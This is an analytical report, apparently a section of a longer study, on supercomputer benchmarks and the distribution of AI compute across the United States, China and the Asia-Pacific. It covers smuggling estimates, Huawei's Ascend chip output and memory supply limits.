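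The third benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves the same kind of problem as HPL but allows "mixed precision". The machine does most of the arithmetic with short numbers, often 16-bit, to get a rough answer, then corrects that answer in several rounds to reach 64-bit accuracy. The scoring formula counts the same number of operations as HPL, so a machine that is much faster with short numbers gets a much higher score. Of the three benchmarks, this one is the closest to AI training.

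| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 2,000 |

LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, although Fugaku is six years older. The gap on HPCG is probably smaller because the two machines read memory at similar speeds. LineShine's 45,360 processors can together read about 181 petabytes a second from their fastest memory, and Fugaku's 158,976 can read about 163.

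On HPL-MxP, LineShine falls to fourth place, behind El Capitan and two other American machines. Its HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times its HPL score, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan and 24.4 times for CHIE-4, an AI cluster owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the small gain to LineShine's design, which uses general-purpose processors and no accelerators. The organisers caution that no single benchmark reflects a system's overall performance (Tech Wire Asia, 2026).

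### How LineShine compares with an AI cluster

Dividing LineShine's HPL-MxP score by the 16-bit speed of an H100 converts it into H100s:

7.92 × 10^18 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 8,000 H100s at peak speed

This comparison is a little unfair to LineShine, because it sets LineShine's measured score against the H100's datasheet figure. At 40% utilisation, matching that score would take 20,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest AI site, had about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, or 74 times as many. The world's top-ranked supercomputer would therefore be a small AI cluster, and an inefficient one, since its 42 megawatts could run about 30,000 H100s with their servers and network.

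Even 20,000 is probably an overestimate, because HPL-MxP is easier to run efficiently than AI training. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training an AI model on 20,480 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (units of two processors) at 1.2 exaflop/s, or 24% of those nodes' 32-bit peak. At that speed, the 29-day example run in the previous section would take 2.6 years, compared with almost five months at LineShine's HPL-MxP speed. A language model would probably take less than 2.6 years, because the model in the paper needed 32-bit numbers and has an irregular structure that is hard to run efficiently.

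The list is not a reliable guide to the fastest machine at 64-bit arithmetic either. xAI never submitted a score for the first Colossus, which has 200,000 chips. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, scored 561 petaflop/s with 14,400 H100s. At the same score per chip, Colossus would reach 7.8 exaflop/s, about 3.5 times LineShine's result. A machine that size would lose some efficiency on a single calculation, but it would come first even at half that score.

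### Why so few new systems appeared

The November 2026 list had 27 new systems out of 500, the fewest since the project began, according to TOP500 (2026). The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new systems on the list a year earlier. The combined HPL score of all 500 machines rose only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s.

In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers attribute its weakening to the AI boom rather than to a slowdown in technology. They say memory and other components are hard to get because hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, buy so much of the supply. They cite estimates by Epoch AI that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. They also describe a shift from "capability systems",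 which run one enormous calculation as fast as possible, to "capacity systems", which handle a large volume of work.

This explanation is plausible, since laboratories with fixed budgets must compete with cloud companies for the same high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia chips. But shortages may not be the whole cause. Cloud companies have little reason to take a large cluster away from paying customers to run a benchmark, so much of the new hardware would be missing from the list even if laboratories could buy all they wanted. China's withdrawal also matters. Its count fell from 31 to 18 between June and November, so at least 13 of the 27 systems that dropped off were Chinese. China once supplied almost half the list but now adds very little to it. The previous record low announced by the organisers was in November 2020, well before the current boom (TOP500, 2020).

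### What national supercomputers do for AI

Researchers have tried to use national supercomputers to make up for scarce AI chips. The best-known case in the region is Fugaku-LLM, a language model trained on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer and released in May 2024 by the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Riken, Fujitsu and several partners. GPUs were in short supply, and the team wanted to show that Japan could train a language model on processors it already had. They first had to rewrite the standard training software, which was written for GPUs. The new version multiplied matrices six times as fast on Fugaku and communicated between processors three times as fast.

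The model had 13 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese, using 13,824 of Fugaku's processors. It scored an average of 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese test of conversation and reasoning, the best result at the time for an open model trained from scratch in Japan. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took:

6 × 13 × 10^9 × 380 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

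Fugaku-LLM was trained on 13,824 processors, 9% of Fugaku, with a combined 16-bit peak equal to that of about 185 H100s. Even the whole of Fugaku matches only about 2,100 H100s by this measure. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could train the same model in about 12 minutes. The project did give Japanese researchers experience of training a model from start to finish on hardware they controlled. Riken plans to have a successor to Fugaku running around 2030.

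National machines are more useful for AI models in science, which are much smaller than frontier language models and often need higher precision. Zhou and colleagues built a model that predicts the forces between atoms. Chemists can use it to search for new battery materials or catalysts. On one test of molecules, it matched the accuracy of a standard quantum-mechanical method and ran about a thousand times as fast. The team trained it with 32-bit numbers because errors from shorter numbers could spoil the simulations.

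Supercomputers also produce the data for such models. Zhou and colleagues used 473 million arrangements of atoms whose energies and forces other researchers had calculated from quantum mechanics. 64-bit machines are still the right choice for this sort of work. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) describes a quantum simulation of that size already run on *LineShine*, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes the same machine's simulation of a whole brain with 100 trillion connections.

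Zhou and colleagues also trained their model on a second Chinese machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which does have accelerators. Its 45,056 chips have a combined peak of 1.5 exaflop/s at 64 bits, about half of LineShine's. At 16 bits, their peak is 21 exaflop/s, equivalent to about 21,000 H100s, so the machine should be better than LineShine for AI. Yet LineShine is the only Chinese system in the TOP500's top ten. Even with two exascale machines, the team had time to fully train only the smallest version of their model, which has about 1 billion parameters. They used the larger versions, of up to 11.5 billion, only to measure speed.

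## How much AI compute is in the Asia-Pacific, and who owns it?

China has about 10% of the world's AI compute. The rest of the Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Gulf and all other countries except the United States together have another 18%. These figures are rough because nobody keeps a register of AI chips like the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Analysts rely on chipmakers' sales, buyers' disclosures, customs records and satellite images. Each source measures something different, so published figures for China range from 5% to 18%.

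### Four ways to count

Sales are the simplest starting point because only a few companies design AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage to estimate how many of each chip those companies have delivered. This is the best way to estimate the world total, about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but it gives little information about where the chips are. Notebookcheck points out that Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, and a company billed in one country can install its chips in another. Chips also may not be running until months after they are counted as sold, because a chipmaker usually records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler.

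Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership by dividing those sales among the largest buyers. It simulates the split many times, with different plausible values for total sales and each buyer's share, and reports the median and a range. For Google's own TPU chips, the median is almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1–4.5 million. These estimates don't show which country the chips are in or who uses them, so chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

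Customs records come closest to showing where chips physically go. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most first appear in Taiwanese export records. But customs codes are too broad to single out these chips. When the United States put a 25% duty on some advanced chips in January 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection had to list three tariff codes and add a technical test to pick out the covered goods within them. Hardware can also cross several borders before anyone uses it, so an analyst who misses a re-export will assign the chips to the wrong country. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to identify the AI-related codes in US trade data and found that Mexico was a key market for both imports and exports.

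Of these sources, only satellite images and permits show individual sites. The images can sometimes show whether equipment is running. In December 2025, Epoch AI's analysts saw snow in the fan holes of some chillers at an Alibaba site in northern China. They concluded that those chillers were off, because warm air from a running one would have melted the snow. But the analysts can't see the chips or who owns them, and they look mainly for very large campuses. Epoch AI's directory covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in November 2026, most of them in the United States. A few thousand GPUs in a rented hall of an ordinary data centre in Tokyo or Mumbai would be almost impossible to spot this way.

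### Where the chips have gone since 2022

In October 2026, Epoch AI published national estimates of AI compute based on customs records and domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes.

The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the estimates. Everyone else's share fell from 28% in 2025 to 22% in early 2026, but they still received more compute than before because the amount sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

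The American and Chinese shares leave about 18% of AI compute for all other countries, or about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. That 18% includes Europe and the Gulf, so Malaysia, Japan, South Korea, India, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia together must have a good deal less. The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Malaysia had about 282,000 H100e running in January 2026, so it alone may have held 8% of all the AI compute outside the United States and China.

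Malaysia is probably the region's largest host of AI compute after China. It imported $4.9 billion worth of GPUs in 2024 and $6.5 billion worth in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese government data cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Notebookcheck calculates that the imports from February to April 2025 equalled roughly 13% of Nvidia's worldwide sales for the quarter.

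Some of those chips left Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Even if the whole difference were AI servers, it would be less than 30% of the GPUs Malaysia imported from Taiwan in those two years, so most of those GPUs probably did not leave by this route.

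Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026 about Nvidia chips, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The ownership of some known importers is also unclear. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, cites press reports that the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS describes a network of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China.

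The evidence for the other countries is thinner, and much of it doesn't measure AI compute. Japan plays only a marginal role in Pilz and colleagues' cluster dataset, despite its record in scientific supercomputing. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a University of Oxford count of at least five AI computing hubs in India and at least four in Japan, but a hub can be any size. Singapore has about 1.6 gigawatts of data centres in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. That is over three times the power of Nusajaya, but it includes data centres of every kind. Customs records are probably least useful for Taiwan, because chips that stay on the island don't appear in export records.

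### Why the estimates for China differ

At least five percentages for China are in circulation:

| China's share | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Compute that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 |
| About 10% | Compute that has ended up in China | 2022 to June 2026 |
| About 11% | Power of the chips that Chinese companies own | Undated |
| 15% | 16-bit speed of known AI clusters | May 2025 |
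| 18% | Number of AI chips that have ended up in China | 2022 to June 2026 |

The 5% figure for China comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and corresponds to a little over 1 million H100e. It covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, would add about 3% of the world total and bring China's share to between 8% and 9%. Because the amount of smuggling is so uncertain, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 13%.

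That range includes the 10% from customs records. Those records may include some smuggled chips, because a shipment that one country conceals can still appear in the other's statistics, as with the Malaysian servers. The ownership and customs figures are therefore compatible, and smuggling probably explains most of the difference between them.

The 15% figure is less reliable as a share of the world total. It comes from a sample of clusters that covers only 10–20% of global capacity, and it predates much of the American expansion of 2025 and 2026. It also measures speed at 16-bit precision, where the United States leads China 4.8-fold in the dataset. At 8-bit precision the lead is 7.7-fold, and China's share would fall to about 10% if all other countries kept their combined 10%. Missing 8-bit specifications probably exaggerate that drop. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same dataset,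 treats its figures for China as a lower bound because so many Chinese systems are undisclosed.

China's share is larger when measured in chips or watts than in compute because its chips are slower. It received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute, so its average chip was about half as fast as the average elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's ownership data, puts China's share at around 11% in gigawatts, about twice its share in compute.

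All five figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that these rented chips would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year, with three quarters of that in Southeast Asia (reported in iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips*, 2026). If the 10% of the world's compute located in China makes up the other 76%, Chinese companies can use about 13% of the world total, with 2–3 percentage points of that in Southeast Asia.

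An independent count gives a similar figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all legal, smuggled, domestic and rented chips and gets about 2.8 million H100e, which would be 14% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. A colleague who started from the needs of China's AI models reached nearly the same number. Despite this agreement, ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

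For most purposes, the best figures are about 10% for compute located in China and 13–14% for compute that Chinese companies can use. Adding the second figure to a Malaysian total would count some chips twice.

### How much American companies own

AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total and more than four times what Chinese companies officially owned.

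The 71% is close to the customs figure of 72% by coincidence. The customs figure estimates how much compute is in the United States, while the 71% includes the many data centres that hyperscalers run abroad and excludes the large clusters that other American companies own at home.

By a rough calculation, American companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute outside the United States at the end of 2025. That is around 1 million H100e, about as much as Chinese companies officially owned in total. The five hyperscalers and xAI together owned about 74% of the world total, and about 69% of the total was in the United States. The 69% is a weighted average of the US share of new compute, which was 72% in 2025, when about two thirds of the total was added, and 60–63% in earlier years. Both the 74% and the 69% could be off by several points. Counting smaller American cloud companies would raise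 the 5% estimate, and some of the compute outside the United States is in Europe.

A country in Asia can host a large cluster without any local company owning the chips. iG lists investments in Malaysia of $6 billion each by Amazon and Oracle and $2 billion each by Microsoft and Google. Any AI chips bought with this money will be listed under Malaysia in customs records but under the United States in ownership data, and the American companies that own them will decide which customers can use them.

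Local developers often have few alternatives to American and Chinese companies, which operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to Oxford researchers cited by ITU. In the ownership data, the five hyperscalers, xAI and Chinese companies own about 79% of the world's compute. All other owners share the remaining 21%, including smaller American cloud companies, European and Gulf owners, and every company and government in the Asia-Pacific outside China.

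### The largest known sites

Epoch AI's directory allows a comparison of three large Asian sites with Colossus 2, the American site that led by both power and compute in November 2026:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Main chips | Date | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX, which acquired xAI | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Nov 2026 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
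| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | Nvidia H100 and B300 (estimated) | Oct 2026 | 473 | 584,000 | 1,235 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei | Ascend 910B and 910C | Aug 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | Jan 2026 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

The three Asian sites together have slightly less than half the compute of Colossus 2, and Nusajaya accounts for most of it.

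Power can be a misleading measure of compute, as the two Chinese sites show. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Horinger has 2.5 times the compute. Nusajaya has 2.8 times the power of Zhangbei and 18 times the compute. Zhangbei has less compute for its power because it uses the H20, a chip Nvidia slowed down for sale in China. A copy of the directory's data published by Globaia lists 213,211 H20s at Zhangbei, which is more chips than the first Colossus had but about a sixth of the compute. H100-equivalents understate Zhangbei's capacity for inference, where the H20's fast memory helps. The lower efficiency of Huawei's chips limits Horinger's compute.

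Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* also gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion, the same as for Horinger. The cost figures don't help in comparing sites, because Epoch AI appears to calculate them from power. The figures for all four sites, including the August estimate for Colossus 2, work out at about $38 million per megawatt.

The table's figures for Nusajaya and Zhangbei are partly forecasts. Epoch AI's latest image of Nusajaya dates from March 2026, when six of the ten buildings it counts were working, with 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100e. Buildings 7 to 10 were nearly complete. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, which brings the estimate to 584,000 H100e in October. More than half of the site's compute depends on this assumed schedule, and all of it depends on an assumption about the chips. Half of Zhangbei's figure also depends on an assumed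 schedule, because three of its six buildings were not yet fully working in the last image. The Horinger estimate is firmer because its latest image is from August 2026. Epoch AI expects another building to open there in late December, which would bring the site to 104,000 H100e.

Comparisons with the leading site go out of date within weeks. In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first by power, at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts. It also reported in November that Horinger had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. That was correct for the August estimate of Colossus 2, but the share is 5.5% using the newer estimate.

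### Why rankings that include planned sites are wrong

Some widely shared country rankings list far more AI compute than exists. For example, *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža that cites Epoch AI's cluster dataset, lists 496 clusters in ten countries with a combined 79 million H100e. In January 2026, two months before the article appeared, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total worldwide sales at more than 15 million H100e, and a later estimate for the end of 2025 is 20 million. The article's figure for the United States alone, 39.7 million, is about twice that later estimate.

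The likely cause is that the dataset lists working clusters alongside planned ones, some with completion dates as late as 2030. Adding up every row therefore counts chips that haven't been made yet. It can also count the same chips twice, because some clusters build on or replace earlier ones in the dataset.

Counting planned sites changes the ranking of countries as well as the totals, because some governments and companies announce their plans and others don't. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information on Chinese projects, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced plans for several gigawatts. Mreža describes the two Gulf states as having few but exceptionally powerful clusters, and China as having many clusters but relatively little computing power. It suggests that China's hardware may be older, but much of the difference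 could come from counting the Gulf states' plans and missing China's.

Counting announced capacity also distorts comparisons within the Asia-Pacific. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale announcements totaling 5 gigawatts in India and 4 in South Korea. At the ratio of compute to power of Malaysia's Nusajaya campus, India's plans would come to about 6 million H100e, ten times the campus's compute. A ranking that included these plans would put India far ahead of Malaysia, where the campus buildings are already standing.

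## Where does China get its AI compute?

China's AI chips come from legal imports, smuggling and Chinese chipmakers. Foreign chips supplied much of the new compute until 2025, but in 2026 Huawei probably supplied most of it:

| Source | Added in 2025 (H100e) | Added in 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 75,000 | probably under 100,000 |
| Smuggling | 480,000 (190,000–1.3 million) | unknown |
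| Huawei | about 500,000 | 880,000 |

The smuggling figure and Huawei's 2026 figure are Epoch AI's median estimates. The other figures are rough calculations, explained below. The table excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

ChinaTalk estimates the total stock of chips inside China at about 1.8 million H100e by adding up everything acquired since 2020. Half of this comes from Chinese chipmakers and about a quarter each from legal imports and smuggling. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lead to nearly the same total. This is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. The remaining differences cancel out, because ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chipmakers that Epoch AI's ownership data omit, while its smuggling estimate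 is about 200,000 H100e lower than Epoch AI's.

China had 1.59 million petaflop/s of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to an official Chinese speech cited in a reader's comment on a ChinaTalk article. If that figure refers to 16-bit performance, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

### Legal imports

US export controls have limited Nvidia's sales to China since October 2022, so most of the chips it has sold there legally are versions it slowed down to comply. ChinaTalk counts about 198,000 A100s bought before the controls, 238,000 A800s and H800s with slower network links, and 1.5 million H20s. The H20s outnumber the rest but supply only 224,000 of the estimated 460,000 H100 equivalents in this category (range 395,000 to 570,000). ChinaTalk considers this its most reliable estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

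Nearly all of the legal imports in 2025 arrived before April, when the United States began to require a licence for the H20. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million GPUs to China in 2024. If most of those were H20s, roughly half a million of the 1.5 million remain for early 2025, equivalent to about 75,000 H100s. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero* quotes a company filing that reports no H20 sales to customers in China in the following quarter. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that sales of data-centre chips there were still essentially zero that autumn.

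In January 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing blocked most of the imports. According to the newsletter AI Central, Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. By April, Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China.

Beijing later let in some H200s. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites anonymous sources saying that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that the figure may include other chips. Nvidia stopped these shipments in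 November without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Sales of $2.4 billion seem too low to account for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. A server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. Even if Nvidia charged a third less, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000. Nvidia may have sold the rest in an earlier quarter or not yet recorded the revenue, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. In any case, probably fewer than 100,000 chips legally entered China in 2026.

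Chinese companies want these chips, but their government doesn't want to depend on them. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes a fear that H200s would tie the country's AI development to a supply that Washington could cut at any time. Epoch AI estimates that China is already 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its model traces chips through the economy and simulates a disruption in Taiwan and a breakdown in trade. The estimate covers semiconductors generally, so AI developers' exposure could be higher or lower.

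The companies have also turned to a weaker chip that needs no US licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source expected Nvidia to supply only 5–10% of the cards. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* reports that commercial deliveries will start in early 2027, so the orders will add almost nothing to China's compute in 2026.

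### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The flow tripled from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

One method starts from indictments and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains. These cover about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other, Megaspeed, the Singapore company mentioned in the previous section, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia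 found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI discounts these allegations, since some may be false and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere. It then divides the discounted total by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators detect. Its central guess for that share is 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

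The other method is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, with orders ranging from a few dozen chips to 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies a plausible range for the number of sellers by a range for yearly sales per seller, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close, but one depends on the detection rate and the other on the average seller's volume, and nobody has measured either. Epoch AI also averages the simulated results of the two methods, which makes the combined range narrower than the range from either method alone. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published range.

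ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e, about a third below Epoch AI's. Both estimate a similar number of chips, but ChinaTalk assumes fewer of them were Blackwells. ChinaTalk raised its median from 240,000 after the Supermicro prosecution became public.

Trade records provide a partial check. China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which would buy roughly 85,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, depending on the chips' generation. Smuggling would explain the gap, but some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and some may already be counted in the diversion cases, so this figure should not be added to the 660,000.

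The evidence for 2026 consists mostly of prices. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, and Blackwell servers cost over 20 million yuan. Demand clearly far exceeded supply. The shortage is consistent with a decline in smuggling after the recent arrests, but rising demand alone could also have caused it.

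### Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chipmakers have made the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Huawei made about three quarters of that total, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu are the next largest. ChinaTalk's range is 560,000 to 1.1 million, mainly because it is unclear how to convert the chips into H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Most were 910Cs, worth about 0.77 H100e each, and the rest were older 910Bs worth about 0.34, so the total was around 500,000 H100e. For 2026 the estimate is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI builds this up from the memory available for each model:

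| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory, slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The mix is uncertain, especially the smuggled part, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans.

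Huawei's output in H100e grew more slowly than the number of chips because the new 950 is worth about half an H100, less than the 910C it replaces. The 950's two pieces of processor silicon are about 40% smaller than the 910C's, probably because a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect. Many 910Cs contained silicon from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through another company in violation of US controls. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process produces more defects.

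These developments were hard to foresee. *Where will China get its compute in 2026?*, a newsletter forecast, expected China to acquire chips equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 800,000 H100e. It expected 60% to be legally imported H200s, about 25% to be Huawei's chips, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. But most of the H200s did not get in, and Huawei's estimated output is over four times the 200,000 H100e the forecast implies. The forecast assumed that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei's output. Without the 950PR, which avoids HBM, and the 910Cs made from older stocks, Epoch AI's estimate of that output would be only about 160,000 H100e.

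### Linking weaker chips together

By linking 384 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 on paper, although each of the NVL72's 72 Blackwell GPUs is faster. The totals below follow from the chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, using the B200 for Nvidia:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip (petaflop/s) | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 16-bit speed of the system (petaflop/s) | 289 | 162 |
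| Total memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,230 | 576 |
| Power of the AI chips alone (kW) | 269 | 72 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 1.8 times the speed and over three times the memory, but its chips use 3.7 times the power. The whole system draws up to 559 kilowatts, so its network and other equipment use more electricity than its AI chips. It is also about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies can buy, according to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

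Inside the CloudMatrix, all 384 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, at 400 gigabytes a second each. Huawei planned to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, in late 2026. That system is too large to give every pair of chips a fast connection, so it joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested.

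Such a large system especially suits expert parallelism, because each chip stores and runs fewer experts. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages in this kind of work are two bytes long, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive messages. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that outsiders should therefore judge Huawei by whole systems and not by single chips. That is reasonable for speed, and the CloudMatrix is a good example. But Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the larger system, and every chip in it still needs scarce memory and manufacturing capacity.

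### What limits Huawei's output

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei will have to compete with other Chinese chip designers for this memory.

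Processor dies seem less scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC to make millions of Ascend dies. SMIC's capacity for advanced chips was due to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

SMIC's technology limits the speed of each chip it makes. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030.

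It has estimated Huawei's output under several assumptions about memory:

| Year | Memory supply | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028 | The same, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030 | Very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

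The share in the second row is lower because that estimate excludes foreign HBM and the slower Chinese memory in the 950PR. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028, while Nvidia's output would grow from 23 million H100e to nearly 100 million. The smuggling scenario is deliberately extreme and would cost over $40 billion.

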